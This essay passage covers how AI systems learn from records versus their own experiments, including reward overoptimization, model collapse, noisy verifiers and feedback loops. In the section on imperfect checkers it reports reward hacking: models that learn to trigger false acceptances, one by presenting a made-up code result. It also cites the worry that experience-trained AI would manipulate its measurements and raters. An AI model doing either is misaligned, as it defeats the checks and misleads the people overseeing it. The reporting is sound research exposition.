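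Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the responses from what the language model normally writes, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.2, for example, the true score would peak at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the equation using up to 1,000 responses and tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data raised the true score.

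Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because the shrinkage formula implies that the true score should keep rising with the predicted one. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors had a different distribution or that something else was wrong. Kwa and colleagues later examined two openly available reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They suspect that the errors depend on quality, so that the responses a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern even in methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model.

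During training, developers often penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty may not help if errors in the predicted ratings have heavy tails. A model could behave normally 99.9% of the time and give a worthless response with a predicted rating of 1,000 the other 0.1% of the time. This would raise its average predicted rating by about 1 while barely changing its behaviour, so the penalty would be small.

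More data allows a wider search, but with quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume normally distributed true scores and prove that the improvement is at most

*σ* × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the true scores, *K* is the allowed departure from the original model (*d*² in best-of-*n*), *M* is the number of comparisons in the training data, and *p* is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. When the data are the limiting factor and *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by less than 40%.

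In their experiments with these amounts of data and up to 8,192 responses per prompt, the best true score grew roughly with the square root of ln *M*. The pattern persisted when noise reversed a third of the comparisons. For the smallest reward model, growth proportional to ln *M* fitted almost as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact form of the curve.

### Cautious rules and their cost

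If an AI can't rule out large errors, it can choose at random from the few options with the highest estimates instead of always taking the top one. The table shows the average true value of the chosen option in the earlier example, where true values and ordinary errors are of equal size.

| Rule | Ordinary errors only | Blunder in one estimate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best of 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
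| Choose at random from the top 10 of 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Take the best of 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The random choice loses 0.4 if there are no blunders and gains 0.9 if there are, so it is worth making here if the AI thinks there is at least a one in three chance that its estimates contain blunders. The rule has to suit the number of options, however, because among 10,000 there would be about ten blunders, which would fill most of the top ten places.

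*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a smoother rule called *soft best-of-n*, which chooses each response with a probability proportional to *e*^(*λ* × score). When *λ* is zero the choice is random, and when *λ* is very large the rule almost always picks the response with the highest score. This rule gives less protection against the blunders in the table, because it would still pick an option with a high enough score almost every time.

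Khalaf and colleagues also offer a method for finding the best *λ* or the best number of responses, using examples with both predicted and true scores. The method relies on their theorem that the true score changes direction at most once as selection becomes stronger, but the conditions they state seem too weak to guarantee this. For example, if every blunder adds exactly 10 to an option's estimate, the winner's true value falls from 1.6 with 100 options to about 1.0 with 1,000. It then rises to 2.3 with a million, because the AI is choosing among about 1,000 equally inflated options.

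Another approach is to penalise uncertain estimates. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal activity on typical responses. When the network predicts badly, the response is probably unusual and its score less reliable, so their rule subtracts a penalty from the score. On a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-*n* peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% with 512 responses. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512.

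On two harder sets of problems, the penalty worked better alone than combined with the reward model's score. Using the penalty alone amounts to choosing the most typical response, so much of its benefit may come from avoiding strange answers. That is sensible for school mathematics, but it could lead to much worse choices where the best answer is original. Yu and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier rule that penalised all unusual responses equally, saying that it rejected some that were really better.

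The same trade-off applies to robots. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot compared up to 75 possible movements at each step and chose the one that a checking program scored highest. The researchers deliberately added errors to the checker. Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of movements compared from one to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a checker without errors.

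Some tasks went much worse. When the robot had to hand over a drink, it succeeded in five of ten attempts with 5 candidates, but in only one of ten with 75. But the researchers picked out such tasks because they showed the problem clearly, so, as with the optimizer's curse, these falls are probably exaggerated.

Soft selection raised safe completion by about 4 percentage points for two kinds of checker error and by about 1 point for the third. Choosing too randomly lost most of the benefit of searching. The true gains may be smaller, because these gains come from the best of several settings, and with 600 attempts per setting, chance alone could easily produce differences of 3 points.

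Khattar and colleagues also tested a rule that rejected every movement the checker predicted to be unsafe. The rule still selected an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. The increase may be partly because larger sets more often contained a movement that passed the check. Stricter use of the same predictions couldn't have prevented these unsafe choices, because the checker had rated them all safe.

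## What tests and experiments reveal that inherited records do not

A robot can't find a fault in its safety checker by studying the checker's scores, but it might by trying a movement somewhere harmless and watching what happens. Records made by other people may also lack the observation an AI needs, and they can't show the effect of a change nobody made.

### A record that points the wrong way

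Suppose a hospital's doctors give a drug mainly to the patients who need it most. Half of the patients are severely ill, and the doctors treat 80% of them. The other half are mildly ill, and the doctors treat 20% of them. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
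| Mild | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 340 (68%) |

The drug helps both groups. But if the files don't record severity, an AI has only the bottom row, where the drug seems to lower the chance of recovery by 18 percentage points. Severity is a *confounder*, something that affects both who gets the treatment and how well patients do.

An AI that relied on this record would stop using the drug, and 50% of patients would recover. The doctors whose decisions it learned from achieve 59%, and treating everyone would achieve 65%. A larger record wouldn't help, because a million patients would show the same recovery rates, 50% with the drug and 68% without it. A better analysis wouldn't help either, because a hospital where severity made no difference and the drug was harmful could have identical records.

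A *randomised trial* solves the problem by letting a coin toss decide who gets the drug. Each group is then half severe and half mild on average, so the recovery rates are

treated: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65

untreated: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.50

The coin also balances every other cause of recovery, including those nobody thought to record. With 400 patients, a trial would typically measure the 15-point benefit to within about 5 points. The estimate from the hospital's files is off by 33 points, no matter how many files there are.

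If the files recorded severity, the AI could compare treated and untreated patients at each level of severity and get the right answer without a trial. It could also learn something from doctors who treat similar patients differently, as with the strict and lenient judges. Without a trial, though, it is hard to be sure that no other confounder remains.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that researchers trained on pneumonia records in the 1990s. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and these patients did better than others with pneumonia. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

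Hormone therapy after the menopause is the best-known case of a trial contradicting a large body of records. Studies of women who had chosen the therapy suggested that it greatly reduced heart disease. When the Women's Health Initiative assigned it at random among 16,608 women, those given the hormones had 29% more coronary disease, according to the trial's 2002 report. In *Observational Studies Analyzed Like Randomized Experiments* (2008), Hernán, Alonso and colleagues re-analysed one of the earlier studies by following women from when they started the therapy, as a trial would. They concluded that the remaining differences came largely from how long after the menopause women started and how long the researchers followed them, so confounding may not have been the main reason for the disagreement. The old records could have given a better answer than people drew from them, but before the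 trial there was little reason to prefer that analysis.

### What logged actions can't show

In *reinforcement learning*, an AI learns by taking actions and receiving rewards. Sometimes it has only a log of someone else's actions, from which it has to judge a different *policy*, or rule for choosing actions. A standard method gives more weight to the logged cases in which the past decision-maker did what the new policy would do:

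estimated value = average over logged cases of [*π*(*a* | *x*) / *b*(*a* | *x*)] × reward

Here *b* is the probability that the past decision-maker took action *a* in situation *x*, and *π* is the probability that the new policy would take it.

Suppose doctors gave drug B to a random 1% of patients with some condition, and an AI is considering giving it to all of them. Each logged patient who took drug B gets a weight of 100 and the rest get zero, so the AI learns only as much from 10,000 records as it would from 100 patients on drug B. If the doctors never used drug B, *b* is zero and the log has no data on it. Researchers use the term *coverage* for the requirement that *b* is above zero wherever *π* is.

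Coverage is harder to achieve when a policy consists of many decisions in a row. If the doctors agreed with the AI's policy on each decision half the time, only one patient in 1,024 would have been treated according to that policy for ten decisions, and about one in a million for twenty. An AI can do better by combining parts of different patients' histories, but only if the file records everything about a patient's present condition that affects what happens next.

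Even complete coverage isn't enough if there is a hidden confounder. Half of the patients in the hospital's files took the drug and half didn't, yet the formula still gives 50% and 68%.

When a log doesn't cover some actions, a learning program has to guess their value from similar ones. It then tends to pick actions it has overrated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. Methods that learn only from logs therefore usually stay close to what people did before, which limits how far they can improve on it. A program that can act for itself will try an overrated action, get a poor reward and lower its estimate.

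In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) isolated the effect of choosing one's own actions. They trained pairs of networks with the same design on Atari video games. One network chose the actions and both learned from the same results in the same order, but the passive network usually did much worse. It could not test its own mistaken estimates by acting on them, as the active network could.

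### Learning Go without human games

The version of DeepMind's program AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play with only the rules. It searched through possible continuations before each move, and its network learned to predict both the move the search selected and the eventual winner. A better network improved the next search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

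After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This score exaggerates the benefit of doing without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. The researchers therefore trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. That network remained better at predicting those moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

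A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program of similar design that had learned from human games before playing itself. The gap between these two is much smaller, so starting from human games seems to have done little harm once a program could test moves for itself. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard opening sequences that people had developed over centuries. It also came to prefer some previously unknown sequences, whose strength can't be measured from records of human games because those records don't contain them.

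All of AlphaGo Zero's gains came from reducing processing error, not from learning about the outside world. The rules of Go already determine the result of every possible game, so the millions of games it played were a form of computation. No known set of rules lets a program determine by computation alone whether a new drug is safe.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI in general should move in this direction. They think human data are running out as a source of progress and future systems will learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more using software that checks proofs.

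Silver and Sutton's strongest argument is that when people rate a language model's answers, the model can't discover good ideas that the raters don't recognise, because they usually judge the answers before anyone has acted on them. Silver and Sutton want rewards that come from measured consequences, such as exam results or a change in someone's resting heart rate. They add that an AI trained on human reasoning from centuries ago would have explained physical events by spirits or gods, and would have needed experiments to find out that it was wrong.

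In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, answers Sutton's version of this argument by pointing out that animals don't start from nothing either. A newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has already given it most of the ability, and he regards training on human text as a crude substitute for evolution. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that an AI rewarded for measured consequences would have reason to manipulate the measurements and the people giving feedback.

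Karpathy's point seems right for tasks where experience is hard to get. A medical AI can't start with millions of terrible treatments the way AlphaGo Zero started with millions of terrible games. It can use inherited information to choose the few experiments worth doing.

### What an observation is worth

The *value of information* is the amount by which an observation is expected to reduce the loss from a decision:

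value of information = Bayes risk without the observation − Bayes risk with it

The expected value of an observation is never negative for someone who reasons correctly, because they can ignore it if it is unhelpful. The exception is when other people change their behaviour in response. An observation is worth making if its expected value exceeds its cost.

Suppose a wrong decision about a patient with an even chance of infection costs 100, and each independent, 80% accurate reading costs 3. As before, a majority vote is wrong 20% of the time with one reading, 10.4% with three and 5.8% with five. Going from one reading to three saves an average of 9.6 and costs 6, so it is worthwhile. Going from three to five also costs 6 but saves only 4.6, so it is better to stop at three. If a wrong decision cost 1,000, eleven readings would be best.

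A second reading is valuable only because it makes a third reading useful. By itself, it cannot improve the decision. If it agrees with the first, the decision stays the same, and if it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and either decision is as good as the other. Someone who asked only whether the next reading was worth 3 would therefore stop at one, even if taking two more would be worthwhile.

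*Sequential testing*, in which the results so far determine whether to continue, does better than taking any fixed number of readings. If the first two of three readings agree, for example, the third can't change the majority. A better rule is to keep testing until one answer is two readings ahead.

| Plan | Average number of readings | Wrong decisions | Cost of readings plus mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
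| No readings | 0 | 50% | 50.0 |
| One reading | 1 | 20% | 23.0 |
| Three readings | 3 | 10.4% | 19.4 |
| Five readings | 5 | 5.8% | 20.8 |
| Until one answer leads by two | 2.9 | 5.9% | 14.7 |

The last rule is about as accurate as taking five readings but uses fewer than three on average, because it takes the most readings from patients whose results conflict. It is an example of the *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

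Choosing a different kind of observation can help even more. In the earlier example of the drug that reverses laboratory results, an unlimited number of reports still left an error rate of 10%. An AI that knew about the drug could ask the patient whether she takes it and reach the same error rate with a single report.

### An AI that orders its own tests

Doctors rarely receive all the evidence at once. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft tested whether AI could decide which evidence to ask for. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The AI or doctor began with a short summary, could ask questions or order tests at a price, and chose when to give a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case supplied the answers.

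OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed about 79% of cases correctly, at an average cost of $7,850 per case. The researchers then had o3 play a panel of five doctors with different jobs, such as listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, arguing against the leading diagnosis and watching the cost. This system diagnosed 80% of cases correctly for about $2,400 each. The model was the same, so the saving came from choosing tests better and stopping sooner. The most accurate version of the system cost more and diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly.

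For comparison, 21 experienced British and American physicians were right 20% of the time and spent almost $3,000 per case. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases. They weren't allowed to use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, partly because they might have found the published answer, but almost all doctors would look something up or refer the patient to a specialist in such cases. The physicians were also generalists, while the journal picks cases that would challenge specialists. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how the system would do against doctors working as they normally do.

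The exercise also had no healthy patients and few with common, minor illnesses, so it couldn't show how often the AI would order needless tests or diagnose a rare disease that the patient didn't have. The AI chose its own questions, but the answering model took its answers from the inherited file, or made up a plausible result if the original doctors hadn't done the test. A trial with real patients would be needed to show that the AI could gather useful new evidence.

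### When the patient supplies the facts

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) shows how much can depend on who gathers the facts. Doctors wrote ten descriptions of people with medical problems. Three language models given the full descriptions named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, 56.3% of the time.

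The researchers then gave the same descriptions to 1,298 members of the British public, who had to decide what was wrong and what to do. Some could consult one of the models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. People with a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time, and on both they did no better than people without one.

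Information got lost in both directions between people and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined, the person's first message left out important facts. The models mentioned a relevant condition far more often than people did in their final answers, so people often failed to recognise or remember good advice. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

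A written case description contains facts that a doctor has already picked out as relevant, so doing well on it shows only that a model can use evidence someone else gathered. To help a frightened patient, the model also has to know which question to ask next. The participants were acting out a description, which may have made them less thorough than people who were actually ill. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but high scores on complete descriptions wouldn't show that they do.

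### The dispute over Claude's enzyme system

It isn't always clear whether an AI has discovered something or inherited the answer. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that its AI model Claude had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years and had described it to Claude. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of his claim.

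Anthropic's scientists gave Claude five examples of *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked for interesting new ones. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and picked out 20 for closer study. One copy noticed a long run of repeated DNA in large viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for an enzyme and an unknown protein.

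Parts of this were already public. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 article in the *Journal of Virology* that described such an enzyme in one virus and the stretch of DNA next to it. Anthropic's claim to novelty rests on recognising the repeats and connecting them with the two genes. Mestre says his group noticed the repeats more than a year earlier. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that document his research, and another scientist told the newspaper that many people in the field knew of these systems. Mestre therefore has a good claim to have made the discovery first, although he hadn't published it.

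It is much less certain whether Mestre's findings reached Claude. He had shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the system, and Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026) reports that Claude could also read some of his group's files and messages. Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists can't see them. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* also finds no established evidence that Anthropic used his unpublished results.

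The company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, offers some evidence that Claude recognised the pattern for itself. They report that the session transcripts show Claude examining the raw DNA and noticing the unusual repeats, and that they traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This makes copying less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model that had learned in training that such repeats were interesting might have examined that stretch of DNA more closely and produced much the same transcript.

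Mestre was also struck that Claude had checked its idea against data from the same 2022 experiment that his group had used, though he accepts that coincidences happen. Both had access to the data, which recorded the RNA that these viruses produce during an infection, so anyone testing the idea might have chosen them.

An experiment could tell us more than further argument about the resemblance. Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training data ended before Mestre's group noticed the repeats. Success would be strong evidence that Claude didn't need their findings, although failure might only mean that the older model was less capable. Anthropic could also plant invented gene systems in the database and see how many Claude finds. To test Mestre's preferred explanation, outsiders would need the exact instructions given to Claude, which Anthropic's scientists did not describe.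 Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist quoted by Scripps News, says four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists or other experts in the field. Such experts could have given the search a lot of direction in a few sentences.

Even if Claude worked alone, it found the system in DNA sequences that other people had collected. It reduced processing error by choosing where to look and noticing something that most readers of the same data had missed. The database couldn't show what the system does. Diario TI reports that early laboratory tests suggest the repeats produce several separate pieces of RNA, but nobody yet knows whether the enzyme uses them.

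A later study from the same laboratory shows more clearly what experiments add. *Vaults* are hollow protein shells that biologists discovered in rat cells in 1986. Their purpose is still unknown. Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins and found possible vault proteins in bacteria and in viruses that infect them. In Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), the biochemist Edward Marcotte says this finding was unsurprising because earlier research had suggested it. He thinks the real advance was the experimental proof that the proteins form shells.

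*Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that researchers put 44 promising genes, which Claude had helped choose, into *E. coli* bacteria. Fifteen of the genes produced protein that the researchers could purify, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like structures. The experiment doesn't settle whether the other 29 genes produce vaults, because a protein that *E. coli* can't make properly might still form them in its natural host.

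## Costs and failures of self-gathered information

Growing the vault proteins in *E. coli* gave researchers evidence that no protein database contained. But laboratory work is slow and expensive, and an AI can produce data much more cheaply by writing it. Developers may run short of human text, so they are tempted to train language models on text from other models. The data processing inequality implies that this text can't contain more information about the world than went into the model that wrote it.

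### When models learn from models

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 patient records, three of which show a rare disease. It learns this rate exactly and writes 1,000 new records, which replace the old ones as training data for the next model. By chance, the new records may contain five cases, or one, or none. If each later model does the same, the disease has a 5% chance of vanishing from the records in the first generation and about a 60% chance of vanishing within ten. After that, no later model can bring it back, because the training data contains no cases to learn from.

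Researchers call this kind of decline *model collapse*. The best-known study is by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024). According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the study found that careless training on model-written content made rare events disappear and narrowed the models' behaviour.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that developers don't have to throw the original data away. When they added each generation's output to all the earlier data, collapse no longer occurred. In the example, the three original cases would always remain. The recorded rate of the disease would also drift less. If new records replace old ones, each generation adds about the same amount of random error (measured as variance), so ten generations add about ten times as much as one. If the records accumulate, the second batch is only half of the data, the third is only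 a third, and so on. The total added is then at most

1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + … = 0.64

times what one generation of replacement adds, however many generations follow.

Whether this avoids collapse depends on what the model is compared with. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Adding nine synthetic batches, 9,000 records in total, to the original 1,000 records does slight harm, raising the variance to about 1.5 times that of the originals alone. Adding 9,000 real records instead would have cut it to a tenth. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also reports that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained only on real data.

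According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. How much real data would prevent it is still an open question. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) says that enough human data will do so but that small, fixed shares won't. The example suggests why. If a share *f* of each generation's 1,000 records is fresh and real, and the latest model writes the rest, the variance levels off at about

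1/(*f*(2 − *f*))

times that of 1,000 real records. This is 1.3 times when half the records are real, 5 times when a tenth are, and 50 times when only a hundredth are.

Proofs about more complicated models reach different conclusions. *Context Collapse* cites one showing that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites another showing that, when a normal distribution is estimated repeatedly, collapse is avoidable even as real data vanish. These results don't necessarily conflict, since they concern different models.

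### What an outside check adds

Synthetic data can improve a model if something outside the model checks them. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.87

A model that trains on the answers a checker accepts has better data than the full set it wrote, because the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If 60% of the model's answers were correct and the checker accepted 90% of both correct and wrong answers, 60% of the accepted answers would still be correct.

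*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested training on model-written solutions to arithmetic problems. Training on 10 million unchecked solutions, 50 times the size of the original training set, produced a model worse than the one that wrote them. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. Imperfect checks also helped. However, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that in the long run a model's knowledge converges to its checker's. A biased checker therefore leads the model away from the truth.

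Software that proves whether a program meets its specification is a very reliable check, but it can't show that the specification describes what the user wanted. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), this kind of software supplied the reward for training. As with Go, computation produced the gains, raising the share of new problems solved from 66.1% to 93.5% on one test and from 56.3% to 100% on another.

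### When the checker is wrong

Training of this kind is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. A model writes several answers to each question, a checking program accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when the checking program makes mistakes. Mathematics checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Software tests more often accept incorrect code.

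Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when training still moves in the right direction. It depends on

*J* = Pr(accept | right answer) − Pr(accept | wrong answer)

In their model, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if *J* is positive, stays the same if *J* is zero, and grows until wrong answers take over if *J* is negative. The checker in the example has a *J* of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A checker's overall accuracy can be misleading. If 95% of a model's answers are right, a checker that accepts everything is correct 95% of the time, but its *J* is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Even a perfect checker can't help with a question the model never answers correctly, because there is no right answer to reward.

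The theory implies that random mistakes slow learning without changing the final result. In practice, training stops at some point, so the mistakes also reduce accuracy. In a coding test by Rad and colleagues, the score was 20.8 with a perfect checker. With *J* at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most mistakes were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

The table shows other measured losses, with scores out of 100. The first four rows come from coding tests in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), where the model scored 48.7 before training. Gupta and Joshi collected the other figures, and the last two rows come from arithmetic tests in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026).

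| Checker's mistakes | Score with a correct checker | Score with the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses all marks for a question, 10% of the time | 90.0 | 89.1 |
| Reverses the marks of single answers, 10% of the time | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Larger language model predicts the test results | 90.0 | 87.1 |
| Smaller language model predicts the test results | 90.0 | 70.4 |
| Reverses marks for 40% of mathematics questions | 75.9 | 72.0 |
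| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 85.6 | 64.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 85.6 | 0.6 |

Random mistakes did surprisingly little damage, though several results come from only one or two training runs. *J* doesn't fully predict the damage either. One Llama model collapsed when the marks were reversed on 30% of questions, even though *J* was still 0.4.

The last two rows show what happens when a model can learn to trigger false acceptances. In the "Certainly" test, the model began its answers with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but it had little incentive to improve once the checker accepted nearly everything. In the "python" test, it wrote code and presented a made-up result as its output. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse completely even if false acceptances are very rare at first, because training makes the answers that cause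 them more common. Systematic false rejections were usually less harmful, because the model learned to avoid the rejected format and then kept improving.

Some systematic faults aren't easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied overly lenient software tests. Nearly half of the undeserved rewards went to programs with real bugs, but the share of such programs didn't grow during training.

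A second check can repair some of the damage. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) send some rejected answers to another checker to estimate how often the first one rejects right answers, then adjust the training to compensate. In one test with many false rejections, this raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. The method has not been tested against false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. For those, Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for some training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to get past a plateau, but preventing collapse required using it for every second step.

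The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model in Gupta and Joshi's review, 44 used one from the Qwen family. In one of those studies, random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The model may have seen the test problems before, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the checker.

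### Patrols that create their own evidence

An AI that observes the real world can still draw wrong conclusions if its decisions determine what it sees next. Some police forces use software to send patrols where it predicts the most crime, and officers then record crime in the places they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as an urn of coloured balls. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits area A or B depending on its colour, and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

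Suppose a police officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, and divides her visits in proportion to the crimes already recorded in each. If patrols should match crime rates, B should get about 52% of them. When she splits her visits evenly, B does produce about 52% of the newly recorded crimes. But she then makes more than half of her visits to B, so its share of new records rises above 52%, which leads to still more visits. In the long run she goes only to B.

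If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols sent to each area in the urn model settles at a random value that depends on the early records. If the log starts with six crimes in A and four in B, A will typically end up with between 45% and 75% of patrols. Years of further patrols won't reveal that the right share is 50%.

The correction is to discard more records from the area that gets more visits. If a share *s* of patrols goes to A, the software keeps each crime found in A with probability 1 − *s* and each crime found in B with probability *s*. The rates at which it adds records are then

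A: *s* × 0.10 × (1 − *s*)

B: (1 − *s*) × 0.11 × *s*

These are in the ratio 10 to 11 whatever *s* is. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to its area's share of patrols has the same effect without discarding any records.

Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on data from Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, and estimates of drug use implied that the first should get 56.7% of patrols. The urn model eventually sent every patrol there without the correction, but settled near 56.7% with it. Crime reports from residents also help, because they are logged whether or not an officer is present. If these reports and patrol findings count equally, their formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to 56.7% but still too high.

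The correction assumes that officers notice, and residents report, the same proportion of crime everywhere. If drug use happens on the street in one area and indoors in the other, the corrected records will still make the first area look worse. The correction also needs some patrols in both areas. A lender faces the same problem with groups it never lends to, and can learn about them only by making some loans that it would reject under its current model.

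### Costs that better reasoning doesn't remove

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists five things that could limit how much extra intelligence speeds up science: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, constraints from human society, and physical laws. Cells grow at their own pace, and experiments on people can take years or decades. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them.

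Suppose a treatment needs two years of analysis and eight years of experiments, where each experiment depends on the results of the one before. An AI that did all the analysis instantly would shorten the project only from ten years to eight. Running more experiments at once wouldn't help unless some of them could start without the earlier results.

Detecting rare events takes large numbers of people. If a drug has a fatal side effect in one patient in 10,000, there is only a 26% chance that at least one case will occur in a trial that gives it to 3,000 people. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 people, some of whom may die from the side effect. For some questions the harm rules out an experiment, as it would if measuring the damage from smoking meant making randomly chosen people smoke for 30 years.

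More measurements don't correct a faulty instrument either. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high and each reading also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the average of *n* readings has an expected squared error of

2² + 1/*n*

If a thermometer is always off by 2 degrees and its random error has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the mean squared error of a single reading is 5. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces this only to 4.01. Finding the 2-degree fault requires another thermometer or something of known temperature, such as melting ice.

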